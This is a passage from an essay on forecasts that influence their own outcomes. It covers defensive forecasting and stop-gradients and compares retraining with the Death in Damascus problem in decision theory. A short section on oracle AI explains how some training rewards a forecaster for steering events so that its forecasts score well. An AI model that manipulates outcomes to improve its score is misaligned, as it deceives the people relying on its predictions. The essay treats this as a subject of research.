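An opponent who could see the drawn forecast would make it rain after 0.4 and keep it dry after 0.5. The expected change would then be 1.47, eleven times as large, and both gaps would keep growing. The school's teachers also see the drawn forecast before they decide on tutoring. Randomising between 0.49 and 0.51 therefore leaves the school's forecasts badly miscalibrated, since every group with a forecast of 0.49 drops out and every group with a forecast of 0.51 graduates.

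If the teachers know only the probabilities, no fixed mixture is nearly stable, but the school can still make calibrated forecasts by adjusting the probabilities from group to group.

### Judging neighbouring forecasts together

The school's mixture of 0.49 and 0.51 is nearly stable but badly miscalibrated because calibration is the stricter test. Calibration is measured separately for groups with a forecast of 0.49 and groups with a forecast of 0.51, whereas the stability gap compares the mixture with a single forecast used for both.

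Foster and Hart propose a test between these two, called continuous calibration. It divides each forecast among overlapping bins, and the shares change gradually with the forecast, so forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 fall into mostly the same bins. About half the groups in those bins drop out.

Foster and Hart's deterministic forecaster can pass this test against any sequence of events, even if each event depends on the announced forecast. At the school, retraining on all past data is enough. The forecasts approach one half while the outcomes alternate, so the errors in each bin cancel. This simpler method would fail on some other sequences.

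Both kinds of forecaster use what Foster and Hart call hedging, which means choosing forecasts so that new errors tend to offset old ones. Random hedging rests on the minimax theorem and offsets the errors only on average, so it fails if the outcome can depend on the randomly drawn forecast. Deterministic hedging uses a fixed point of a continuous function and works with certainty, so the forecast can be known before the outcome is settled. However, the deterministic forecaster can no longer make any claim about 49% forecasts separately from 51% forecasts. Most decisions lose little by this because few people would act differently on the two numbers, but the teachers at the school do act differently on them.

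### Defensive forecasting

Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, survey a family of algorithms that find such forecasts quickly. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced the approach in 2005. Before each forecast, the algorithm adds up its past errors, giving more weight to past cases that resemble the present one:

$$S_t(p) = \sum_{s<t} k\big((x_t,p),(x_s,p_s)\big)\,(y_s-p_s).$$

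Here $x_s$, $p_s$ and $y_s$ are the features, forecast and outcome of case $s$, and $k$ measures how similar two cases are. If $S_t(1)$ is zero or positive, past forecasts were on balance too low in similar cases, and the algorithm announces 1. If $S_t(0)$ is zero or negative, it announces 0. Otherwise $S_t$ changes sign between 0 and 1, and repeated halving finds a forecast where it is zero. In all three cases

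$$(y-p)\,S_t(p) \le 0$$

for either outcome $y$, so the new error never reinforces the old ones. The average weighted error then shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by $\sqrt T$ after $T$ forecasts.

The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the outcome after seeing the forecast. The 1954 results required the public to react continuously to the forecast, whereas this guarantee requires only that $k$, which the forecaster chooses, be continuous in the forecast.

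A poor choice of $k$ makes the guarantee nearly useless. If $k$ is always 1, the algorithm checks only that the average forecast matches the average outcome. Perdomo and Recht show that it can meet this requirement by repeating the last outcome as its next forecast, and the two averages then differ by at most $1/T$. At the school, this is plain retraining, and every forecast is wrong even though the forecasts match the outcomes on average.

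### From calibrated forecasts to a stable mixture

More demanding tests rule this out. Multicalibration uses a whole collection of test functions $c(x,p)$, and requires

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,c(x,p)\,(y-p)\,]\,\big| \le \epsilon_0$$

for each of them, where $\epsilon_0$ is the permitted error. A test might pick out students with poor attendance, for example, and check that the forecasts for them are right on average.

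Perdomo uses online multicalibration to build a randomised forecaster for outcomes that its forecasts influence. An algorithm such as defensive forecasting makes forecasts for $n$ people in turn, learning each outcome before making the next forecast. Each round produces a rule that turns features into a forecast. For a new person, the forecaster draws one of the $n$ rules with equal probability, much as the no-regret reduction does with models. With 100 tests, Perdomo's bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the error is at most 0.1 after about 44,000 people.

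The link to stability takes one line of algebra. For a rival rule $h$ that forecasts $h(x)$,

$$(p-y)^2-(h(x)-y)^2 = -(p-h(x))^2 - 2\,(p-h(x))\,(y-p).$$

The left side is the rival's advantage. The first term on the right is never positive. The second averages to nearly zero if the forecaster's errors $y-p$ are unrelated to both the forecast $p$ and the rival's forecast $h(x)$, which multicalibration can test. If the tests are $p-\tfrac12$ and $h(x)-\tfrac12$ for every rival $h$, the stability gap is at most $4\epsilon_0$.

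The competing rules can be any collection, including neural networks, and the outcome may change abruptly when the forecast crosses a cutoff. Perdomo assumes squared loss and binary outcomes, and also that a forecast can change a person's outcome but not their features. The last assumption holds for a school's records of past attendance, but not when loan applicants adjust their records to get a better score.

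Forecasts that pass these tests can still be nearly the worst available. In Perdomo's example with the one-point jump, choosing between 0.5 and a value just above it with equal probability can come as close as desired to passing every continuous test. The average squared loss is about 0.25, nearly the highest of any forecast. Always forecasting 0, or always forecasting 1, would make the outcome nearly certain and have a loss of 0.01.

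### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

A forecaster who takes this influence into account usually has a reason to give up self-consistency. The expected squared loss of a forecast $p$ is $p^2-2pf(p)+f(p)$, and its slope is

$$2\,\big(p-f(p)\big) + (1-2p)\,f'(p).$$

The first term moves the forecast toward the true chance, and the second moves it toward values that make the event more predictable. For the bank run, the first term is zero at $p=0.9$ but the second is −0.51, so raising the forecast lowers the loss. The newspaper's loss is lowest when it forecasts a run with 100% probability, which raises the true chance to 94.6% and reduces the loss from 0.09 to 0.054.

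Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random linear reactions with five possible outcomes. The forecasts with the best expected score were on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the distance between the two lists of five numbers. For yes-or-no events, a suitable scoring rule can make this error as small as desired if the slope of $f$ has a known limit, but the penalty for a given error must then vary enormously across the range. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

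*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) instead considers changing the training of oracle AI, a proposed type of system that only answers questions about the world. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when computing a slope. Applying it to $f(p)$ removes the second term above, and the remaining slope is zero only at a self-consistent forecast.

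Ordinary gradient training on observed outcomes has the same effect, because it compares each forecast with an outcome that has already happened. Small steps then lead to a nearby self-consistent forecast if the slope of $f$ there is less than 1. In the bank run example, the slopes at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64, so training can settle at 0.1 or 0.9 but not at 0.6. Both have a loss of 0.09, and the starting forecast determines whether the probability of a run ends up at 0.1 or 0.9. Treutlein and colleagues consider this safer than a system that selects a preferred outcome, but they would rather have an oracle that predicts only what it cannot influence.

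They also prove a result about regret against an expert who knows the true probability $f(p_t)$ in every round but not the outcome. This is a stricter standard than the best fixed forecast. If the reaction is continuous, average regret against this expert goes to zero if and only if the average distance between $p_t$ and $f(p_t)$ does. Even then, the forecasts need not converge and may switch between self-consistent values.

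Some kinds of training reintroduce a reward for influencing the outcome. Policy-gradient methods and Q-learning try different forecasts and favour those that score well, including those that score well because they changed the outcome. A search over training settings can do the same if it keeps the setting with the lowest total loss. Even with training that avoids this, a system may pursue a different objective in situations the training did not cover.

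Suppose the event in a prediction market responds to the average of all traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital, and each trader minimises squared loss. If $f$ has a slope of at most 1, a trader with 1% of the capital has an incentive to misreport the event's probability by at most half a percentage point. For a trader with half the capital, the limit is 25 points. A market of small traders therefore settles close to a self-consistent forecast, but a few large traders can move the market's forecast away from it.

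Treutlein and colleagues note that an agent could also ignore its influence because of how it makes decisions. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only the effects of its choice. If the agent believes that its forecast is correlated with the event but does not cause it, the agent would treat the event's probability as fixed when choosing a forecast.

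## Death in Damascus and choices that undermine themselves

An agent who treats an event as fixed can still be unable to settle on a choice if leaning towards any option is evidence that another would be better. The best-known example comes from *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978), the chapter that introduced causal decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man rides through the night to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) traces versions of the tale back to at least the ninth century.

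Gibbard and Harper turned the tale into a decision problem by letting the man know how Death works. Death fills in an appointment book weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions. The man dies if the book lists the city he is in, and lives if it lists the other one. The man can't change the entry now, but his choice is strong evidence of which city is listed.

### What each city is worth

The causal expected utility of an act depends on the agent's current probabilities for facts that the act cannot influence. Here the only such fact that matters is the entry in the book. If $K$ is a possible entry and $\mathrm{Cr}(K)$ is the man's current probability for it, an act $A$ is worth

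$$\mathrm{CU}(A) = \sum_K \mathrm{Cr}(K)\,U(A,K),$$

where $U(A,K)$ is the value of doing $A$ when the entry is $K$.

Suppose that Death predicts with 99% accuracy, that survival is worth 1 and death 0, and that $p$ is now the man's probability of going to Aleppo. His probability that the book names Aleppo is then $0.99p + 0.01(1-p)$, or $0.01 + 0.98p$. He survives in Damascus if the book names Aleppo, and in Aleppo if it names Damascus, so

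$$\mathrm{CU}(\text{Aleppo}) = 0.99 - 0.98p, \qquad \mathrm{CU}(\text{Damascus}) = 0.01 + 0.98p.$$

| Probability of going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Value of Aleppo with a travel cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.745 | 0.255 | 0.645 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.255 | 0.745 | 0.155 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.09 |

The more the man leans towards one city, the better the other looks. The two are equally good when his probability of going to Aleppo is $p = 0.5$. If the ride to Aleppo lowers the value of going there by 0.1, they are equally good at $p = 0.88/1.96$, or about 0.449, where each city is worth 0.45.

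At the tie without a travel cost, the man values each city at 0.5. He doesn't know which city the book names, so he would have an even chance of surviving if he were to go to either one. But he is also 99% sure that he is about to die, because whichever city he ends up in is probably the one Death predicted. Much of the dispute about the case is over which of the two numbers should guide him.

### Ratifiable options

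An option is **ratifiable** if it still has the highest causal expected utility once the agent is sure of choosing it. Neither city is ratifiable. When the man is sure of going to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 0.01 and Damascus 0.99, and when he is sure of staying in Damascus, the values reverse. Adding a travel cost of 0.1 does not make either city ratifiable. Staying in Damascus would become ratifiable only if the cost reached 0.98.

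A reliable predictor does not always make every choice undermine itself. In the version of Newcomb's problem in *No Regrets* (Arntzenius, 2007), Mary can take box A alone or take both A and B. Box B contains $1. Box A contains $10 if the predictor expected her to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Once Mary is sure she will take both, she expects box A to be empty, but she would still get $1 less by leaving box B behind. Taking both is therefore ratifiable, even though she expects to get only $1.

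Ratifiability can also favour an option that looks terrible. Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria* adds a third city, Homs, and replaces Death with the god Dionysos, who has probably predicted the man's choice. If Dionysos expects the man in Aleppo or Damascus, he will meet him there and make him join some unpleasant revels. If Dionysos expects him in Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in Aleppo and Damascus. If the man goes to Homs, another god will torture him there, whatever Dionysos predicted.

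| Choice | Aleppo predicted | Damascus predicted | Homs predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Only Homs is ratifiable. A man who is sure of going there expects the gas, so torture, at −20, is the best he can do. But a man who goes to Aleppo or Damascus probably loses only 1. Schwarz is unsure whether to accept Homs as the rational choice. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, commenting on the post, would go to Aleppo or Damascus. He holds that the best choice is the one that brings the best news about the difference it makes. A man who chooses Aleppo expects it to be 9 better than Homs would have been, whereas a man who chooses Homs expects it to be only 5 better than the alternatives.

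### Deliberating in small steps

If the man becomes certain of going to whichever city currently looks better, he never settles. At $p = 0$ Aleppo is better, so he moves to $p = 1$, where Damascus is better, so he moves back to $p = 0$, and the cycle repeats for as long as he keeps thinking.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as more gradual, most fully in his 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. The agent compares each option with the status quo, which is the average value of the options weighted by the current probabilities of choosing them. He becomes more inclined towards options better than the status quo, revises his beliefs about the world to match, and compares again. Skyrms says such a rule "seeks the good".

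A simple rule of this kind moves $p$ by a fraction $k$ of the difference in value between the cities:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + k\,(0.98 - 1.96\,p_t).$$

Each step multiplies the distance from 0.5 by $1 - 1.96k$. With $k = 0.25$, a man who starts at 0.9 moves to 0.704, 0.604, 0.553 and 0.527. With $k = 0.75$, he overshoots, going to 0.312, 0.588, 0.458 and 0.520, but still approaches 0.5. When $k$ is above about 1.02, the swings grow until he alternates between being certain of one option and being certain of the other.

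Whether the man oscillates therefore depends on how he revises his beliefs as well as on the problem he faces. Armendt explains that the man is guaranteed to reach the tie without oscillating if he adjusts continuously, and is also guaranteed to reach it if he adjusts in separate steps that shrink suitably over time.

Arntzenius gives a more general argument that a resting point exists. If there are finitely many acts and states, and small changes in the agent's probabilities always lead to small changes in the revised probabilities, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some assignment of probabilities unchanged. The argument does not cover a predictor who pays the agent for being undecided and pays nothing as soon as the agent is certain. Arntzenius thinks this exception is harmless, because no physical system that obeys continuous laws could react so abruptly.

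### Acting from a tie

Deliberation stops at $p = 0.5$, but this does not determine which city the man goes to. Arntzenius, Armendt and the philosopher James Joyce agree that a man who reaches this tie regards both cities as equally good. They disagree about why he should reach it and whether he has to.

Arntzenius proposes "Piaf's maxim", that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. A man who firmly decides on Aleppo violates it, because he wishes he had chosen Damascus as soon as he takes his own decision into account. Arntzenius concludes that an ideally rational person is always at a resting point of deliberation, and at the best one if there are several. He calls this state a mixed decision, but it consists only of having certain probabilities for one's own acts. His theory therefore evaluates beliefs, not acts, which he concedes is "odd, to say the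 least".

Joyce derives the tie from the rule that an agent should use all freely available, relevant information before acting. The man's own inclinations are such information, because they are evidence about the appointment book. Until he reaches the tie, each new assessment gives him information he has not yet used. At the tie he may pick either city.

Armendt thinks causal decision theory needs neither requirement. At every moment, the rational act is the one with the highest value given the agent's beliefs at that moment. Deliberation takes time, and an agent who has to stop early may rationally act on the beliefs he has. Armendt's practical advice to an agent who foresees where the deliberation leads is to "just pick". The agent then doesn't have to find the exact tie, which can be difficult when the payoffs or the predictions are uneven.

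The advice is also harder to accept when Death predicts one choice more accurately than the other. Suppose Death is right about 99% of those who go to Aleppo but only 80% of those who stay in Damascus. The cities tie at $p = 0.38$, where each is worth 0.5, so the man may pick either. Yet 20% of those who stay survive, compared with 1% of those who leave. A causal decision theorist has to treat this difference as evidence about what is written in Death's book, not as a reason to stay.

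Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, raises a further difficulty about carrying out any pick. As the man saddles his camel, he becomes more confident that he is leaving. At $p = 0.6$, Aleppo is worth 0.402 and Damascus 0.598, so he should unsaddle the camel. To leave at all, he must either stay undecided until it is too late to turn back or go through with a plan he now thinks is worse. Plommer finds the first implausible and the second uncomfortable, and leaves the problem unsolved.

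### Letting a coin decide

Being undecided between the cities differs from tossing a coin. An undecided man gives each city a probability of 0.5 but has no method of choosing. A man who tosses a coin performs a mixed act, letting a chance device choose with set probabilities, and he can be certain that he will toss it.

The value of the toss depends on what Death can foresee. If Death can foresee only that the man will toss a fair coin, the toss gives the man an even chance of survival, wherever Death is waiting. If Death can also foresee how the coin will land, the man survives 1% of the time, or never if Death is infallible. Plommer argues that the story assumes Death can foresee how the coin will land, since otherwise a coin would be enough to cheat him.

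A mixed act can be ratifiable against a predictor who responds only to the mixture. Plommer gives the example of a game show in which one of two boxes contains $100 and a contestant who opens box A gets an extra $10. The host can predict how likely the contestant is to open each box, but not which one the contestant will open. If the probability of opening A is above 55%, the host puts the money in B. If it is below 55%, the host puts the money in A. If it is exactly 55%, the host puts the money in A with probability 45% and in B with probability 55%. Each box then has an expected value of $55, so a contestant who opens A with probability 55% has no reason to change.

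Tossing a fair coin is a stable choice only if Death randomises too. If Death always went to Damascus when he foresaw a fair toss, a man about to toss the coin could do better by going straight to Aleppo.

#### Penalties and second thoughts

Death could punish randomising. Armendt cites a version by the philosopher Paul Weirich in which Death, on learning that the man has used a chance device, interrupts his other appointments and finds the man wherever he is, so the coin doesn't help him. Armendt replies that such a penalty is an extra restriction on the man's options and need not apply in ordinary cases. But he also warns against solving a problem by adding options, which is what giving the man a coin does. Arntzenius similarly argues that people hardly ever have a suitable chance device, and that someone who has one faces a different problem.

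The man might also ignore the result of the coin toss. Suppose the ride to Aleppo lowers his payoff by 0.1, Death is equally likely to be in either city, and the toss selects Aleppo. Going is now worth 0.4 and staying 0.5, so the man wants to stay. If he would stay however the coin landed, and Death can predict this, Death will be waiting in Damascus and the toss will not have helped him.

He can avoid this by handing over the choice, for example to a driver who takes him to the city selected by the coin toss. Without a travel cost he has less need of a driver, because a toss Death can't foresee gives him no information about where Death will be, and both cities are still worth 0.5 after the coin lands. But if Death can foresee the toss, the result is evidence that Death will be in the selected city, and the man will want to go to the other one.

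#### How to value a mixed act

Plommer's main objection is that Arntzenius and others miscalculate the value of a mixed act when the predictor can foresee its outcome. They average the values of the two cities, which gives 0.5 at the tie. But a man who is sure he will toss a coin whose outcome Death can foresee is also 99% sure he will die.

In Plommer's illustration of the mistake, you are about to adopt two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be cats or dogs. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is one that he is a dog. A friend proposes that you bet on "dog" if Tom turns out to be a cat, and on "cat" if Tom turns out to be a dog. You are certain to lose, because brothers belong to the same species. Averaging two fair bets gives the wrong answer when the event that selects the bet is connected with the event that settles it.

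For the man in Damascus, each city should therefore enter the average at its value when he actually ends up there. A coin that sends him to Aleppo with probability $p$ is worth

$$p\times 0.01 + (1-p)\times 0.01 = 0.01,$$

while going straight to Aleppo is worth $0.99 - 0.98p$ and staying is worth $0.01 + 0.98p$. For every $p$ between 0 and 1, both are better than the coin, so no mixed act is ratifiable. Plommer proves the same for any choice between two acts in which neither act is ratifiable and each act is equally strong evidence about the world whether the agent chose it directly or through a mixture.

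The coin can be worse than both of the acts it chooses between because the value of going to each city includes the chance that the man escapes Death by changing his plan. If the coin would have sent him to Damascus, Death is in Damascus, and he escapes by riding to Aleppo instead.

The error also matters in Andy Egan's case of the psychopath button, which kills all psychopaths when someone presses it. In Plommer's version, Paul values pressing at 10 if he is not a psychopath and at −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. His probability of being a psychopath is 95% if he presses and 5% if he does not. Pressing and not pressing tie when his probability of pressing is 1/22, because his probability of being a psychopath is then 1/11. Arntzenius's method gives the mixed act of pressing with probability 1/22 a value of 0. Its actual value is −4.3, because Paul is a psychopath in 95% of the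 cases where the mixed act leads him to press.

One might object that a die cannot be correlated with Paul's mental health. Plommer replies that, as the case is described, pressing the button is always evidence of psychopathy, which would be false if Paul could use a die to break the correlation. So the averaging is wrong for the case as described, but a real die could still work, since it would probably break the correlation.

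Plommer accepts part of Arntzenius's theory. If a mixed decision is only a set of probabilities for one's own acts, he agrees that a rational agent ends up with the probabilities Arntzenius names, though he prefers Joyce's reason for them. He rejects Arntzenius's promise of a decision without regret. He also rejects Joyce's view that nothing the agent does when the options are tied can be wrong, because he thinks the agent may choose either city but may not rely on a coin toss that Death can foresee.

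### Paying for an unpredictable coin

Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) lets the man pay a small fee to let a coin toss choose his city, and Death cannot foresee the toss. If the fee is 0.05, the toss has an expected utility of 0.45. Whatever the man believes about the appointment book, at least one city has a causal expected utility of 0.5 or more, so causal decision theory never recommends the toss. Yet half of those who pay survive, and almost nobody else does. Ahmed takes this as a counterexample to causal decision theory.

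In a reply also titled *Dicing with death*, Schwarz objects that the argument leaves out deliberation. The man cannot settle on either city, because leaning towards one makes the other better. Deliberation can only leave him undecided, so something else must break the tie. Schwarz quotes the philosopher William Harper's remark that such an agent "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device". The man's indecision might therefore randomize his choice as the coin would, without the charge.

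Whether it does depends on what Death can foresee. The table compares causal decision theory with evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that the agent performs it. In the table, Death is never wrong about what he can foresee.

| Death can foresee | Causal theory: action and average payoff | Evidential theory: action and average payoff |
|---|---|---|
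| Neither the toss nor how indecision ends | Stay undecided, 0.5 | Pay for the toss, 0.45 |
| The toss only | Stay undecided, 0.5 | Choose either city, 0 |
| How indecision ends, but not the toss | Stay undecided, 0 | Pay for the toss, 0.45 |
| Both | Stay undecided, 0 | Choose either city, 0 |

Evidential theory does worse in the top two rows. The third row is Ahmed's case, where Schwarz withdraws the recommendation to stay undecided. If Death can foresee how indecision ends, being undecided is worth 0, while each city is worth 0.5 to an undecided man, so indecision is not stable. Paying for the toss is not stable either, because a man who is sure of paying would expect to do slightly better by riding straight to Aleppo and saving the fee. Causal decision theory therefore has no stable recommendation in this case.

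Schwarz adds that paying is appealing only because the fee is small. If the fee were the loss of both arms, a man about to pay it would see that riding to Aleppo offers the same chance of survival with his arms intact. Schwarz suggests that causal decision theorists might rank the unstable states by their own expected value, which would put paying for the toss first. This reply defeats the charge that the theory recommends a fatal choice, but the theory then either makes no recommendation or needs an added rule to reach the answer Ahmed wanted.

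### When indecision is fatal

In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz removes the coin and makes indecision dangerous. Death predicts the man's acts with only 60% accuracy, but Death's sister will kill the man at once if his deliberation leaves him unsure what to do. A firm choice of either city gives him a 40% chance of survival and indecision gives him none, so he should surely choose a city. But as soon as he settles on Aleppo, Damascus looks better, with a 60% chance of survival against 40%, and the reverse happens if he settles on Damascus.

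This case is a problem even for Arntzenius, who treats the final state as a set of beliefs with no chance mechanism behind it, because the sister responds to the beliefs directly. Arntzenius might dismiss her as he dismisses discontinuous predictors, since she reacts abruptly to the difference between certainty and doubt. But she could ignore slight doubts and kill the man only if he is seriously undecided, and that would still rule out stopping at the tie.

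Gallow replies that indecision should not count as an option. If it did, Brouwer's theorem would still guarantee a resting point, which puts no probability on being undecided and one half on each city. But that resting point seems to be the same indecision that the theory has just ruled out, so the theory would both require and forbid it. Schwarz agrees that indecision is not a further option, but maintains that a theory which allows deliberation to end in indecision must still count the harm this causes.

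He considers several ways out without adopting one. Perhaps every choice is irrational, or decision theory does not apply when no choice is stable. Perhaps a backup rule should select among unstable choices. The man could also evaluate "Aleppo or Damascus" as a single option before choosing between the cities. He could then rule out indecision and accept that whatever counts against the city he picks would have counted equally against the other.

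### Other diagnoses

Evidential decision theory avoids the instability. The man has a 1% chance of survival whether he goes to Aleppo or stays in Damascus, however strongly he leans towards either. With a travel cost of 0.1, he stays. More generally, according to the Alignment Forum's entry *Death in Damascus*, he chooses the city where he can spend his last days more comfortably. He would pay for a toss that Death cannot foresee if the fee were below 0.49.

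Arntzenius argues that evidential reasoning fails in a different case. Suppose the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each game, a reliable source tells Mary whether she will win her bet. If she is going to win, she gets $2 by betting on the Red Sox instead of $1, and if she is going to lose, she loses $1 instead of $2. As an evidential decision theorist, she therefore always bets on the Red Sox, and loses an average of 70 cents a game. If she ignored the announcements and always bet on the Yankees, she would gain an average of 70 cents a game.

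Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, propose functional decision theory, in which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. If Death predicts the man by working through the same procedure, a different output would have led Death to write a different city in the book. The man then has almost no chance of surviving in either city at any stage of his deliberation, so it is worth paying a fee to decide by a coin toss that Death cannot foresee. Levinstein and Soares regard Ahmed's case as evidence that causal decision theory recognises too few kinds of dependence between an act and the world.

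Levinstein and Soares's theory requires an account of what would follow if a procedure had an output that it cannot have, which is like asking what would be true if seven plus five were thirteen. In a draft of the paper, they acknowledge that they know of no formulation that avoids this requirement, and that the theory also requires a measure of similarity between procedures. The theory gives clear answers when Death runs an exact copy of the man's reasoning, but less clear ones when Death relies on the man's habits or horoscope.

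The Alignment Forum entry also describes an approach based on how Death decides whom to warn. If Death warns a man who would have died in Damascus, he might flee to Aleppo and live. So if people can respond to a warning in any way, Death cannot warn everyone who is about to die and always be right. The man's best response to a warning may depend on how responding that way affects his chance of being warned.

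Gibbard and Harper saw the instability as a peculiarity of the situation, not a fault in their theory. Armendt defends a similar view against Egan's murder lesion case, in which Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10, and not shooting 0. She is a good shot, but a brain lesion that causes people to attempt murder also ruins their aim. She initially thinks she is unlikely to shoot and therefore unlikely to have the lesion, so shooting has the higher causal expected utility. Egan objects that shooting would be irrational, because she would then confidently expect to miss.

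Armendt replies that once Mary expects to miss, causal decision theory favours not shooting, and that Egan's objection applies the verdict on her earlier beliefs to her later ones. But if she thinks further, deciding not to shoot is evidence that she lacks the lesion, and shooting looks better again. Armendt compares the theory to an adviser who changes his advice as new information arrives, and sees no reason to distrust such an adviser. The comparison explains why each piece of advice can be right when it is given, but here the client's decision to follow the advice produces the information that overturns it. An institution that retrains in full on the data from its latest model can cycle in the same way.

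## What retraining and Death in Damascus share and where they differ

A school that retrains switches to the forecast that would have been best for its last group of students. The man in Damascus switches to the city that looks better given where he now expects Death to be. The school's switch changes the next group's outcomes, and the man's switch changes his beliefs about Death's book, so in both cases the reason for switching disappears.

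Two papers co-authored by Caspar Oesterheld connect parts of the two subjects. In their work on scoring rules, Oesterheld and colleagues describe retraining a forecast as a game. One player announces a forecast $p$, the other replies with the true probabilities $f(p)$, and each retraining is the first player's best response to the second player's last move. A stable forecast is a Nash equilibrium of this game. They link a stable forecast to causal decision theory, for an agent who deliberates until nothing changes, and the optimal forecast to evidential decision theory. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, prove that a common type of learning algorithm can settle only on ratifiable choices. The other pairings in the table follow from comparing the definitions.

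| Retraining | Death in Damascus | Basis for the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | City the man currently intends to choose | Comparison of definitions |
| Data the model produces | Death's location, as the man now estimates it | Comparison of definitions |
| Retraining on those data | Choosing again while treating Death's location as fixed | Oesterheld and colleagues, for forecasts |
| Stable model | Ratifiable option | Oesterheld and colleagues, for forecasts; Bell and colleagues, for learned policies |
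| Optimal model | Option with the best expected result, given that the agent chooses it | Oesterheld and colleagues, for forecasts |
| Two-cycle | Endless reconsideration | Comparison of definitions |
| Moving part of the way to the retrained model | Changing one's mind in small steps | Same formula |

The last pairing is exact. The man who adjusts his probability $p$ of going to Aleppo in small steps follows the rule $p_{t+1} = p_t + k(0.98 - 1.96\,p_t)$, which is the same as

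$$p_{t+1} = (1-k)\,p_t + k\,(0.98 - 0.96\,p_t).$$

This is the partial update from the linear model, with $a = 0.98$, $b = -0.96$ and $\eta = k$. The man's deliberation therefore stops converging when $k$ reaches the linear model's step-size limit, $2/(1-b)$, which is about 1.02.

The two problems have different causal structures, however. Deploying a forecast changes the students' outcomes, whereas riding to Aleppo has no effect on what Death wrote weeks ago. By the standards of causal decision theory, the man is therefore right to treat Death's location as fixed. The school makes the same calculation when it retrains, but it is wrong to treat its data as fixed, because the next group of students will react to the new forecast. A causal decision theorist who ran the school and knew how students react would deploy the optimal forecast of one half and leave it in place.

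### Damascus as a problem with two models

Death in Damascus can be compared with retraining by treating the two cities as the only available models. A city has a loss of 1 if Death is there and 0 if he is in the other one. If Death never errs, each city has a loss of 1 on the data it produces and 0 on the data the other produces. The school that may forecast only 0 or 1 faces the same problem, with the two forecasts in place of the cities.

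Suppose the man goes to Aleppo with probability $q$ and Death responds to the drawn act. Death is then always in the same city as the man, so the average loss is 1. In the pooled data, Death is in Aleppo a share $q$ of the time. A fixed choice of Aleppo would have a loss of $q$ on these data, and a fixed choice of Damascus a loss of $1-q$. The stability gap is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(q) = 1 - \min(q,\,1-q) \ge \tfrac12.$$

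Every mixture has a gap of at least $\tfrac12$, which the fair coin attains, so no mixture is close to stable. In Schwarz's argument against indecision that Death can foresee, the values of staying undecided and of choosing either city also differ by $\tfrac12$.

The smallest possible gap shrinks as Death becomes less reliable. If he predicts the drawn act with accuracy $c$, the gap is at least $c - \tfrac12$. That minimum is 0.49 for the usual 99% accuracy and 0.1 for the 60% accuracy in one of Schwarz's examples.

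Now suppose Death responds to the mixture. He knows $q$ but cannot foresee the draw, and he goes to Aleppo with some probability $r$ that depends on $q$. The man's average loss is $qr + (1-q)(1-r)$, and the better fixed city has a loss of $\min(r, 1-r)$. If Death copies the man's probabilities, so that $r = q$, the gap for $q \le \tfrac12$ is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(q) = (1-q)(1-2q),$$

and the same formula with $1-q$ in place of $q$ covers the other half of the range. The gap is zero at $q = \tfrac12$. A man who tosses a fair coin survives half the time, and no fixed city would have done better.

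The coin is stable here only because Death also randomises. In the last row of the table, he instead always goes to the more likely city, or to Aleppo if the two are equally likely.

| Death's response | Gap if the man always goes to Aleppo | Gap if he goes with probability 3/4 | Gap for a fair coin | Chance of death with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the drawn act | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
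| Copies the man's probabilities | 1 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goes to the more likely city | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first and third rows have the same gaps, but a fair coin doesn't help the man in the first and saves him half the time in the third. The gap measures only how much better a fixed city would have done than the mixture. In the third row, the gap stays at $\tfrac12$ because Death's response jumps when $q$ crosses one half, much as the school's teachers could defeat every mixture of forecasts by applying a sharp cutoff to the average forecast.

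### Why forecasts can be nearly stable and cities cannot

Students respond to the forecast the school actually draws, and the corresponding case in Death in Damascus is the less favourable one. Farina and Perdomo still guarantee the school a mixture of forecasts with a gap as small as it likes, because the school can use forecasts close to the cutoff, which have no equivalent in Damascus.

A forecast of 0.49 leads the whole group to drop out, which gives a squared loss of 0.2601. If everyone had graduated instead, the loss would have been 0.2401. The students' reaction always produces the worse outcome for the forecast, but here that adds only 0.02 to the loss, compared with 1 for a forecast of 0 or 1. The school can therefore reduce the reaction's effect on its loss by moving its forecasts towards one half from either side. The man has no such option, because in either city the reaction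 determines whether he lives or dies.

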